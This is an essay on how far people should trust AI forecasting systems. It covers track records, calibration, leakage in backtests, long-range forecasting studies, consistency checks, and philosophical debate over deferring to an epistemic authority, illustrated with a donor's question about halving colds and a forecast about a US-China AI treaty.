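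A voter could ask an AI whether she would be better off in four years under one party or the other, and ideally how much of any hardship came from a natural disaster and how much from the government's response to it. Shulman expects an enormous effect if even 5% of voters took the answers seriously and switched parties accordingly. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly but all chose the same party, its margin would improve by five percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election. Politicians would start competing for these voters by trying to make people better off.

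They might not all move the same way, however. A voter who cares most about rents and one who cares most about crime could read the same forecasts and choose different parties. It is also unclear who would make up the 5%, since Shulman himself thinks that people who follow politics closely often do so to have their opinions confirmed. He answers that readers of the *New York Times*, for example, like flattery but also value a source that seems rigorous and honest, so some would move if they could clearly see which sources were more accurate.

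The better this works, the more valuable control of the forecasts becomes. Harford warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. If 5% of voters decide an election, a company that could secretly shift the forecasts a little might choose the winner.

### Opinions certified by their score

Chatbot makers mostly avoid this problem by having their products decline to give opinions on controversial questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls this mostly good, since nobody wants a pushy AI evangelist. But he is also disappointed that AIs can't form beliefs on the questions where good thinking may matter most, even as people hand over more and more of their thinking to AI. He expects that someone will eventually have to let AIs have opinions, and fears that the opinions will be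 those of the companies, of government regulators, or of whichever mob can threaten a company's sales.

His alternative is to let AIs hold opinions in the form of forecasts. People would certify a method because it had predicted events better than other methods on a shared test, and then accept its output on disputed questions as the AI's view, without having to approve the conclusion in advance. Similarly, a buyer and a seller of gold can both accept a scale tested with known weights, even though one of them will dislike the reading. If someone asked how to vote, the AI would describe the likely results of each candidate's victory, such as a recession or a boom.

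Alexander suspects that people would accept forecasts more readily from a machine. When a human expert gives a candidate an 11% chance, many people complain that the number is too precise to be real, but they are used to computers giving such numbers in science fiction. An AI can also become widely known for good forecasts, as Nate Silver is for elections, and unlike him it could answer everyone's questions.

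A good score rules out many bad methods, but methods with nearly the same score can still disagree. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch estimated 1% and Preseen estimated 2.2%. The second estimate is more than twice the first, but as with their forecasts about colds, the scores would hardly show which system was better. The test questions also differ from the ones people want opinions on, such as how mass immigration will affect Western societies over many decades.

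### Agreeing before anyone knows the answers

Alexander rejected both forecasts. His movement had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the systems weren't good at this kind of question. His reason was that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But he admits that it looks bad to complain that other people will stubbornly ignore AI forecasts and then dismiss the first one that seriously challenged his worldview.

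Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of his ideas, thinks this reaction is a reason to make the case for trusting AI methods before their results are known. In many controversies, nobody yet knows which side careful AI methods will support. People who sincerely believe something should expect a reliable method to confirm it, so both sides of an argument about, say, the minimum wage could agree today to give such a method significant weight. Once the results are out, the losing side has a motive to deny that the method is reliable.

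People can go back on an agreement like this. A party that promised to respect the forecasts would still want to find fault with them after losing, and could always claim that the system had changed. An early agreement at least makes this more awkward, particularly if it names the tests the system must pass.

Science has a similar arrangement called Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. Shulman says that these studies replicate about as well as they should, while perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate. This suggests that committing in advance helps, although a journal must publish a study it has accepted, and voters don't have to believe a forecast.

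### Advice that people already ignore

Even proponents doubt that better forecasts would quickly change much. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that governments already keep policies that no honest, well-informed person really supports, and asks why one more expert opposing them should make a difference. Most people have a chatbot on their phone that could correct many of their mistakes, yet Alexander still sees clever people post false claims every day that they could have quickly checked with an AI, sometimes one they are building themselves.

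Gooen, who develops forecasting tools, similarly thinks institutions make bad decisions more often because of conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness than because of a lack of intelligence. He thinks somebody was usually already recommending the right choice. Forecasters struggle to produce estimates that are relevant to decisions, and decision-makers often ignore the relevant ones. He guesses that a firm whose overall strategy improved by 20% might increase its profits by only 0.5%, because profits depend so much on execution and on advantages the firm already has.

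People could also choose AIs that tell them what they want to hear. Shulman says few would pay for a service that openly lied to them, but many might accept one that treated their religion or party as beyond question and reasoned normally about everything else. AI would make such products cheaper and more convincing. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, but an AI could write endless sophisticated arguments for it. Shulman thinks AI will make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

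Alexander's optimism rests partly on the history of science. The first people to adopt scientific methods did so because the theory persuaded them. Many others followed when the methods led to useful industrial discoveries and to answers that agreed with other evidence. Creationists still exist, but public beliefs have changed a great deal, and the beliefs behind government policy have changed even more. He hopes for a similar change, but faster. Experts made some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and trust in expertise fell. If AIs make some very good calls over the next decade, people might gradually get used to relying on them.

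Forecasters have a harder time proving themselves than engineers did, though. Anyone could see that a steam engine worked, even without knowing any physics. A single 70% forecast is never clearly right or wrong, and if a government heeds a warning and prevents a pandemic, the public can't see that the warning was right. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because people can check their predictions every day, and governments readily adopt their tools. In June 2026, Britain's Foreign Office and its weather service announced a project to help other countries with AI weather forecasting (Hunt, 2026, *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*). Forecasters of wars and elections might have to publish thousands of predictions before the public noticed how good they were.

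### What governments and firms do now

Governments and international bodies already use AI to forecast conflict, although most of these systems are not the general-purpose forecasters that compete on Metaculus. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* describes two models trained on records of past violence, CAST and VIEWS. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, which predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted VIEWS. A university in Munich is building a "prediction hub" for Germany's defence ministry that will also analyse images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras.

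These models have had some successes. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023, but this is a single result chosen by the organisation that runs the model. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds only three public models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once fighting has begun. He considers all of them unreliable at predicting new conflicts, where early warning would help most.

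The RAND think-tank has a more general system, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. When the magazine asked it about Iran, it gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have said. The system had no access to classified intelligence, and RAND staff did not vet the result, which they would normally do for a government client. RAND describes the approach as a hybrid of probabilities, scenario-building and other foresight techniques. In its example of how forecasting can serve a client, RAND starts with a decision about how to position NATO forces in Poland, turns it into the question of whether Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, and breaks that into smaller questions, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces.

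None of these accounts includes an example of a decision that a forecast changed. Officials may keep such decisions secret, but the public evidence shows only that institutions consult forecasts. Among firms, the best-documented users are those that can profit directly from forecasts, such as the investment firm Bridgewater, which built its own forecaster, and the startups that trade on theirs. Alexander expects businesses to start asking AI forecasters how much a new product line will earn.

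Researchers have begun to publish AI forecasts for the public. Bright Line Watch includes the AI systems' reasoning in its comparison of AI and human forecasts. It also gives a version of the political scientists' forecasts corrected for pessimism, and that pessimism is a small example of the bias Shulman hopes a trusted forecaster would remove. The comparison is imperfect because one of the AI systems, Mantic, made its forecasts in mid-June, while the experts could answer until late July.

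The best AI systems now forecast about as well as people do, but some policy experts advise against relying on AI at all. Early in 2026, in Atlantic Council's *AI and the future*, Emerson Brooking said that any policymaker who simply asked a language model what would happen next would be very poorly served. He is probably right about ordinary chatbots, which still trail the specialised systems. His colleague Tess deBlanc-Knowles distrusts AI forecasts of world affairs more generally because human decisions drive so much of geopolitics, but that makes forecasting hard for people too.

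Making forecasts public, as Shulman's plan requires, can also put people in danger. Scognamillo warns that a regime may respond to a prediction of unrest by cracking down before anything has happened. In April 2026, the International Organisation for Migration predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. The organisation left some geographical detail out of the published forecast, and The Economist links this to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people.

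## How much does a good record say about a new question?

A track record is an average over questions that have already resolved. It is a good guide to a new question that closely resembles them, just as a surgeon's results with a thousand broken wrists are a good guide to the next broken wrist. It is a weaker guide to how far the donor should trust the 7% forecast about the common cold, because most of the questions in the record are about politics, conflict and markets and were forecast only months ahead. Her question is about medicine and won't resolve until 2040, fourteen years after the forecast.

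### Errors that cancel out

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events in economics and 100 in foreign policy. Ninety of the economic events and seventy of the foreign policy events happen. That is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall, but only because its underconfidence about economics cancels out its overconfidence about foreign policy. Someone who consults it should read its "80%" as 90% on economics and 70% on foreign policy.

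The Brier score barely reflects the problem. The system scores 0.16 over the 200 questions, and it would have scored 0.15 if it had assigned 90% and 70% to the right questions.

A stricter test would require calibration within each subject. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed a general version called multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, originally to make algorithms fairer. Their example is a bank that predicts who will repay a mortgage. In a community where few people can repay, an algorithm might simply give everyone the community's average. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank would turn away the members who could have repaid. Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and a group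 can be defined by several traits at once.

No forecaster could be calibrated for every possible group. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can pick out a group of events that all happened, for which the forecasts were too low. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor objects that the forecaster gave her sunny days a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny. Multicalibration therefore covers only groups that someone could have identified from the information available at the time.

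Checking such groups separately can expose a forecaster who looks perfect on average. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom becomes pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and so is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Her forecasts are clearly more useful, but her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. The paper treats this as a weakness of calibration as a measure. The example also supports checking subgroups, since anybody who read the newspapers could have listed the front-runners, and 1% was much too low for them.

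In principle, developers can fix these errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any set of predictions multicalibrated without making it less accurate. But getting enough data is difficult. To detect that events given an 80% chance in some field happen only 70% of the time, one needs about 110 resolved questions in that field, all with forecasts near 80%. This number allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real error. A season of FutureEval has only 99 questions that both the professionals and the bots answer, across all subjects and probabilities.

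ForecastBench has many more questions, but they are very unevenly distributed. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions, 3,220 of which came from a single database of armed conflicts. Only 297 were about health or biology, and 215 of those came from templates filled in with Wikipedia data. That leaves the donor with 82, few of which are likely to resemble a question about nasal sprays in 2040. Multicalibration wouldn't help her much either, because its guarantee holds for new cases from the same population as the data, and nobody has data from the 2030s.

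### One percent or two

Small errors matter most when the event is rare and very costly. In the earlier example, a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion made it worth spending $100 billion a year to halve the risk. If the chance is really 1%, the same spending breaks even only if it eliminates the risk.

Suppose that events to which one AI forecaster assigns a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, while events to which another assigns a 1% chance happen 2% of the time. It takes a very long record to tell the two forecasters apart. After 100 such forecasts each, we would expect one event for the first and two for the second. But there is a 26% chance of two or more events for the first, and a 13% chance of none for the second, so the worse forecaster could easily look better.

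After 800 forecasts, we would expect 8 events and 16. If we distrust any system with 13 or more, we will wrongly distrust the good one about 6% of the time and catch the bad one about 81% of the time. The usual formula, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the bad system, gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 792,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 8,000 forecasts.

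These questions would also have to be independent, and questions about world events often aren't. Many questions about American politics and the economy in 2025 depended on who won the presidential election in 2024. If our 800 questions came in groups of ten, and the outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only about as much evidence as 420 independent questions.

Shared causes also make it easier for a lucky forecaster to finish first. A careful forecaster who wasn't sure who would win that election had to average over both outcomes. One who assumed a winner, and based all his other forecasts on that, had roughly an even chance of doing much better than her. Among many systems with different biases, the top-ranked one is therefore likely to be one that happened to assume the right outcome. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest,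 who admitted choosing his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They don't know whether language models do anything similar, since the models they discuss are not very consistent from one question to the next.

A good average score is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. The paper gives the example of a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no idea about the coin flips gets a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who has no idea about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips gets about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster would rank higher on the leaderboard, even though the first would be more useful to someone worried about disasters.

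### Answers that leak from the past

Waiting for hundreds of rare events could take years, so developers test their systems on past ones. Outcomes can leak into these tests through training data and later articles, and Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions alone can give the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer in 2025 includes the question in a test made up only of questions that have resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A system could therefore answer No from the date of the test, without any information about her health.

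They looked for this problem in published test sets. It made forecasting unnecessary for at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and at least 10% in another. Researchers had generated the questions in a third set from news articles after the fact. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Even weak classifiers used such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this set correctly.

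Search engines also leak information about later events, even when they only return old pages. The researchers searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. Pages about the city's virology institute featured prominently, although the institute only became internationally famous during the pandemic. The pages may have been that old, but the engine's ranking reflected what people came to care about later. An AI forecaster asked to predict the events of 2020 would have received a strong hint. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't remove this kind of hint.

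A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an official cutoff of October 2023, replied that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15th. They caution that this may have been a good guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October.

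They also say they have no proof that leaks inflated anyone's results, and they found fewer obvious problems in ForecastBench. Leaks can't explain the bots' near tie with professionals on FutureEval, where everyone forecasts before the outcome exists. But a company that claims to forecast accurately ten years ahead can hardly have tested this on anything except past events.

Training AI forecasters on past events raises a similar problem. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman imagines a model whose data ends in 2002 and which is then trained to predict later years. Once training corrects its forecast about a recession in 2008, its answers about unemployment and health will also change, because it now has information about the recession. It will seem better at forecasting when it has only learned some history. Developers could train it on events in date order, but Paleka and colleagues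 point out that this only teaches it to predict the near future.

Some subjects offer far more separate cases to learn from than others. A model could predict what will happen next year to each of a million workers and learn something from nearly every one, because their lives are mostly separate, but it has only one 2008 recession to learn from. Shulman contrasts this with the board game Go, where an AI can play millions of games against itself. To learn as much about recessions, it would need to observe billions of planets with different economies. He still expects advanced AI to forecast the economy much better than people do, since it could reason better and use data that economists have overlooked. But even a superb record of predicting individual careers would be little evidence of whether the same system could foresee a recession.

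### From months to decades

No forecaster based on a large language model has been around long enough for a ten-year forecast to resolve, so the little evidence about long-range forecasting comes from people. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Even when a forecast is precise, the information needed to check it may be secret, untrustworthy or impossible to find.

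*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) followed precise forecasts for 25 years and scored them. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, and 34 did so in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

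Specialists in nuclear proliferation did considerably better than the others on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on the border questions. They averaged 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measured discrimination over time, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

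| Questions and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Forecasts 25 years ahead can thus be much better than guesses, but their accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. Someone who knew only the five-year scores for nuclear weapons would have been too optimistic about borders. The follow-up discusses an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who suggests that a country needs a few definite things to build a bomb, such as the technology and a motive, whereas borders change for all sorts of local reasons. If he is right, the donor's question may be one of the better ones for long-range forecasting, since halving colds also depends on a few definite steps.

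The study is too small to support much more than this. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in those years. The specialists had given each of them a 71 to 75% chance over 25 years, while the other participants gave 51 to 54%. But the specialists also gave Iran 52%, and they would have had almost no advantage if every country had been as hard to predict. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their forecasts were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the results by asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

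They also asked in 1997 whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat over the next 25 years. The proliferation specialists put the chance at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used them, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, and their reputation would have suffered because they had been less worried than the others. A forecaster who dismisses a rare disaster will have an excellent record on it until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such risks because it penalizes this mistake much more than the Brier score does.

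AI may eventually let us test long-range forecasting without waiting decades. Shulman suggests giving a system only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it can predict quantum mechanics. But this test would have the same shortage of independent events. For example, once developers had corrected its forecast about quantum mechanics, the system would also have a hint about nuclear weapons.

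### The treaty that Alexander wanted

FutureSearch put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1%, and Preseen put it at 2.2%. Scott Alexander set both forecasts aside despite the systems' good records because he thought the question was outside their range.

There are good reasons to think this. Neither system has a record on treaties of this kind, because there haven't been any. Even finding out whether such events happen 1% or 2.2% of the time would take almost 600 of them by the formula above. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also reports the question without a deadline, and a 1% chance by 2028 is a very different claim from a 1% chance ever.

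But the same objections apply to the question about colds, which also concerned something unprecedented and looked ahead to 2040. Yet Alexander was pleased with those forecasts and didn't call the question out of range. The obvious difference is that he badly wanted the treaty. He would have a better case if he had listed in advance the kinds of questions on which he wouldn't trust the systems, or if he could honestly say that he would also have ignored a forecast of 40%.

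He gives no figures for his claim that AI experts have sometimes made better predictions about AI than superforecasters. Metaculus forecasters had given the bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Metaculus Cup, so its win fits the idea that forecasters underestimate AI. But this is weak evidence, since something with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI, and neither side changed the other's views much. The long-run questions have not resolved, so we can't tell from the tournament which side to trust on them.

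Suppose, though, that forecasters really do underestimate AI progress, and that the AI systems have the same bias. The treaty would still depend on politicians in Washington and Beijing. Imagine that the 1% came from a 20% chance of very fast progress, with a 4% chance of a treaty in that case and a 0.25% chance otherwise:

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%.

If the true chance of very fast progress is 60%, the chance of a treaty rises to 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 0.25% = 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a treaty might remain unlikely even after a threefold error about AI progress. To get to 10%, Alexander would also have to believe that the systems' forecasts are badly wrong about how governments would react to fast progress. They could be, since no government has ever faced it. But this is a claim about diplomacy as much as AI, and forecasters have a good record on geopolitics over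 short periods.

Alexander was therefore right to doubt the exact figures, but he should have given them some weight. Someone who had thought a treaty was 30% likely should probably have lowered that estimate a lot after seeing two forecasts near 1%. Even a 2% chance of a treaty might justify continuing his movement's work if enough depends on it.

### What can be checked before the outcome

Alexander could also have checked his forecast by asking FutureSearch separately for the chance of very fast progress, and for the chance of a treaty with and without such progress. If the answers didn't combine to give 1%, at least one of the forecasts had to be wrong, and he could have found this out without waiting for any of the questions to resolve.

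Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules that any set of correct probabilities must obey. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event guarantees another, the second can't be less likely than the first. The chance that A and B both happen must equal the chance of A times the chance of B given A.

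A forecaster who breaks these rules loses accuracy unnecessarily. Suppose an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them is sure to win. Whoever wins, its squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Forecasts of 50% for each would have reduced the total to 0.50, without the AI knowing anything more about the election. The paper measures inconsistency in a similar way, as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

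The researchers tested these rules on forecasters built from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. The rule about A and B was the most informative. Forecasters that broke it more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Other rules were much less useful. On the news questions, the forecasters whose probabilities for an event and its opposite were furthest from adding up to 100% were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The sample of forecasters was also small, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

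Even good models of the time often failed these tests. In more than half of the cases, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites at least as badly as a forecaster who gives two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning. Today's systems may well do better, particularly those that average several forecasts.

People's long-range forecasts show a similar link between consistency and accuracy. A risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years if it stays constant, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. In the study of nuclear weapons and borders, most people who started at 10% or more didn't raise their forecasts enough for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the right increase and were also the most accurate.

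The donor could run a few checks of her own for about $8 each. She could ask for the chance that colds halve by 2035, which can't be higher than the 7% for 2040, and the chance that they fall by at least a quarter by 2040, which can't be lower than 7%. She should start a fresh query each time so that the system can't adjust one answer to fit another. If it gave 10% for 2035, she would have good reason to distrust the 7% as well.

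If the forecasts are consistent, she learns much less. A system that gave 3% for 2035, 7% for 2040 and 20% for the smaller fall would be consistent, but so would one that gave 12%, 28% and 60%, and they can't both be right. A forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the ten rules but is useless. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's answers to related questions to make them more consistent. The forecasts did become more consistent on the rules the program used, but they didn't reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on other rules.

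The checks could therefore lose much of their value if developers started training their systems to pass them. The researchers suggest having a second AI look for the questions on which a forecaster is most likely to contradict itself. They have also published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once those outcomes are known, researchers can test whether the systems that were most consistent years in advance were also the most accurate.

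## When is it rational to adopt a forecast in place of one's own view?

Suppose again that the donor had put the chance of halving colds at 30% before FutureSearch gave her 7%. Even if she trusts the system's record, she has to choose between adopting the 7% and settling on a slightly higher number that gives her own estimate some weight. Philosophers argued about this choice long before AI forecasters existed, mostly with human experts and churches in mind.

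### The argument from the track record

Dropping the 30% is called preemption. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) defends it as the rational response to an authority. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz held, roughly, that someone normally has authority over people who would act better on their own reasons by following his directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. In Zagzebski's version for belief, a source has authority for a person who conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting the source's belief than by working the matter out herself. In a second version, she must judge that the borrowed belief is more likely than her own to survive her later reflection. The second version suits the donor, who will have fourteen years to reflect before she learns the outcome.

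The argument for preemption starts from the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Its premises are that the authority is right more often than the user on questions of this kind, and that her own reasons don't help her pick out the cases where it is wrong. If both are true, then whenever she overrules the authority, she is more likely to swap a right answer for a wrong one than the reverse, so she should follow it every time.

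Raz illustrated this with advice on whether to sell shares. Suppose an adviser is right about 80 shares in every 100, an investor is right about 60, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 44 shares, and the adviser will be right about 32 of these. If the investor always follows the advice, he gets 80 right. If he follows his own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets 70.

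But his own view is still evidence. When he and the adviser agree, they are right 86% of the time, and when they disagree, the adviser is right only 73% of the time. He should take the adviser's side either way, but with less confidence after a disagreement. Because a forecast is a probability, it matters a good deal that preemption leads him to the right side with the wrong level of confidence.

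Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), accepts that authorities provide preemptive reasons but rejects this defence of the claim. According to Zagzebski, he objects that an investor must either sell or not sell, whereas a believer can also suspend judgment, and in some disagreements this avoids the worst result, a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also recommend suspending judgment, and that people will do best to follow that recommendation too, unless they care more than usual about avoiding falsehood.

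The objection is weaker against forecasts, which already come in degrees. If the donor moved from the system's 7% to 50% because she disagreed with it, that wouldn't be the safer choice. If the true chance is 7%, her expected Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the 0.065 for repeating the forecast.

Raz and Zagzebski mostly had people and institutions in mind, but Zagzebski allows that a GPS system can be authoritative because it finds the way better than the driver does. She agrees with a critic that authority between people also involves trust, which a navigation system can't provide. An AI forecaster seems to be an authority in the weaker sense that a GPS system is, which is all the track-record argument requires.

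### Huemer's case against thinking for oneself

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of authority. He imagines an ordinary person interested in a public controversy, such as gun control or creationism, on which many experts have published. In his terms, she could adopt the view of most experts (Credulity), give up on finding the answer (Skepticism), or assess the arguments herself, giving no weight to who believes what (Critical Thinking). Philosophy textbooks recommend the third, but Huemer argues that it is never the best of the three in ordinary cases.

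When experts agree on a question, a layperson who thinks it through and reaches the same view gains nothing over simply believing them. If she disagrees with them, the mistake is probably hers, since they are intelligent, know more than she does and have spent longer on the question. If she can't decide, she has probably missed a truth she could have learned by believing them. When the experts disagree, she should suspend judgment, because she probably can't settle a question that people with all those advantages couldn't. Huemer compares her to a man with chronic abdominal pains, whom nobody would advise to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself.

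*Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* also has a clever argument about an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking. He studies a difficult question about the nature of morality and reports his conclusion to his professor. She wouldn't adopt it merely because he had reasoned carefully. But if his reasoning isn't reliable enough for her, it is hard to see why it should be reliable enough for him. The same applies to someone who has spent a weekend reading about tariffs. She wouldn't change her mind because a stranger had done the same amount of reading and reached the opposite conclusion, so she shouldn't give her own conclusion any more weight than the stranger's.

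Huemer argues on practical grounds that people who have not studied a question should defer to the experts rather than weigh the experts' views together with their own. A non-expert's impression should count for less than one expert's, and there are many experts, so including it would help little. People also tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and Huemer thinks this risk outweighs the small benefit.

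Huemer's argument for Credulity (adopting the experts' view) over Critical Thinking (assessing the arguments oneself) seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers recommend Critical Thinking, and a reader who followed Credulity would believe them. Huemer answers that he is addressing the philosophers, some of whom have to assess an argument directly before anyone can defer to them about it. Deference to AI forecasters has the same limit, since people can't establish that a system is reliable by asking it, and somebody must check its scores.

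Huemer makes exceptions for private decisions that no expert has discussed, and for subjects where a layperson has good reason to think that bias has made the experts worse than she is at weighing the evidence. AI forecasts shrink the exception for private decisions, since anyone with $8 can get an opinion on a question that no expert has considered. The exception for bias still applies, and it would cover an AI system that its maker has biased.

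### Lange's case against preemption by AI

Lange agrees that a reliable AI can be an authority, but he doesn't think its verdict should replace the user's own reasons. He argues that three standard objections to preemption by human experts are stronger when the expert is an AI.

One risk is uncritical deference. Experts make mistakes, and sometimes they miss a consideration that a layperson knows about. An AI with an excellent record can seem infallible, so users may wrongly assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Another risk is entrenchment, because people whose community has taught them to trust a bad authority may lose the means of discovering that it is bad. AI systems can also shape what their users read, including the evidence users would need to judge them. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users.

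The last objection is that people who defer lose their own reasons for what they believe. A human expert who asks a patient to set aside her reasons can usually offer others, but many AI systems give only a conclusion. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features most influenced it gives up her own medical reasoning and gets none to replace it.

These objections apply more to software that labels X-rays than to the forecaster the donor used. A forecast of 55% does convey doubt. FutureSearch gave her a long explanation with 212 sources, though it may not reflect how the system reached its number. Public scores also make the system's failures easier to notice than those of most pundits. Entrenchment remains a serious worry, because one company could supply people with both their news and their forecasts.

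Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with her own. He would have her withhold or reconsider deference under four conditions:

| Condition | What it could mean for the donor |
|---|---|
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system | Testers have scored it on events months away, and her question resolves in 2040 |
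| Signs of unreliability: evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | It has regularly been too pessimistic about new medicines |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees | Another forecaster with an equally good record says 25% |
| Novel evidence: she has independent reasons that it plausibly did not consider | A friend has told her the unpublished results of a trial |

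If none of the four applies, she defers. Lange is closer to his opponents than the names of the two views suggest, because preemptionists allow exceptions too. Zagzebski, a defender of the Catholic Church's teaching authority, accepts that a believer may conscientiously reject a particular teaching, though someone who did so very often would have less reason to regard the Church as an authority. *Preemptive Authority*, a defence of preemption, argues that a layperson can reject some outrageous expert judgments, but not simply because they are outrageous, since some outrageous judgments are true. Alexander's rejection of the treaty forecasts would have to meet the same standard.

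Lange's conditions cover when the donor should stop deferring, but not what she should believe instead. The donor's question is outside the range on which the system was tested, but she has no record on any question, so the mismatch is no reason to go back to 30%. A known bias is often a reason to correct the forecast instead of discarding it. If two good systems give 7% and 25%, she might settle on something in between, but neither forecast supports 30%.

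Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to detect when one of his conditions applies. Tournaments such as FutureEval now provide much of this, but only for questions that resolve within months.

### How much weight one's own view deserves

Arithmetic settles a good part of this dispute. Suppose the donor and an AI forecaster both estimate when the first nasal spray against colds will go on sale. Neither leans towards early or late dates. The AI's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is a = 1 year, and the donor's is u = 3 years. Let r be the correlation between their errors. If she takes a weighted average of the two estimates, the weight on her own that minimizes the expected squared error is

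w = (a² − r·a·u) / (a² + u² − 2r·a·u).

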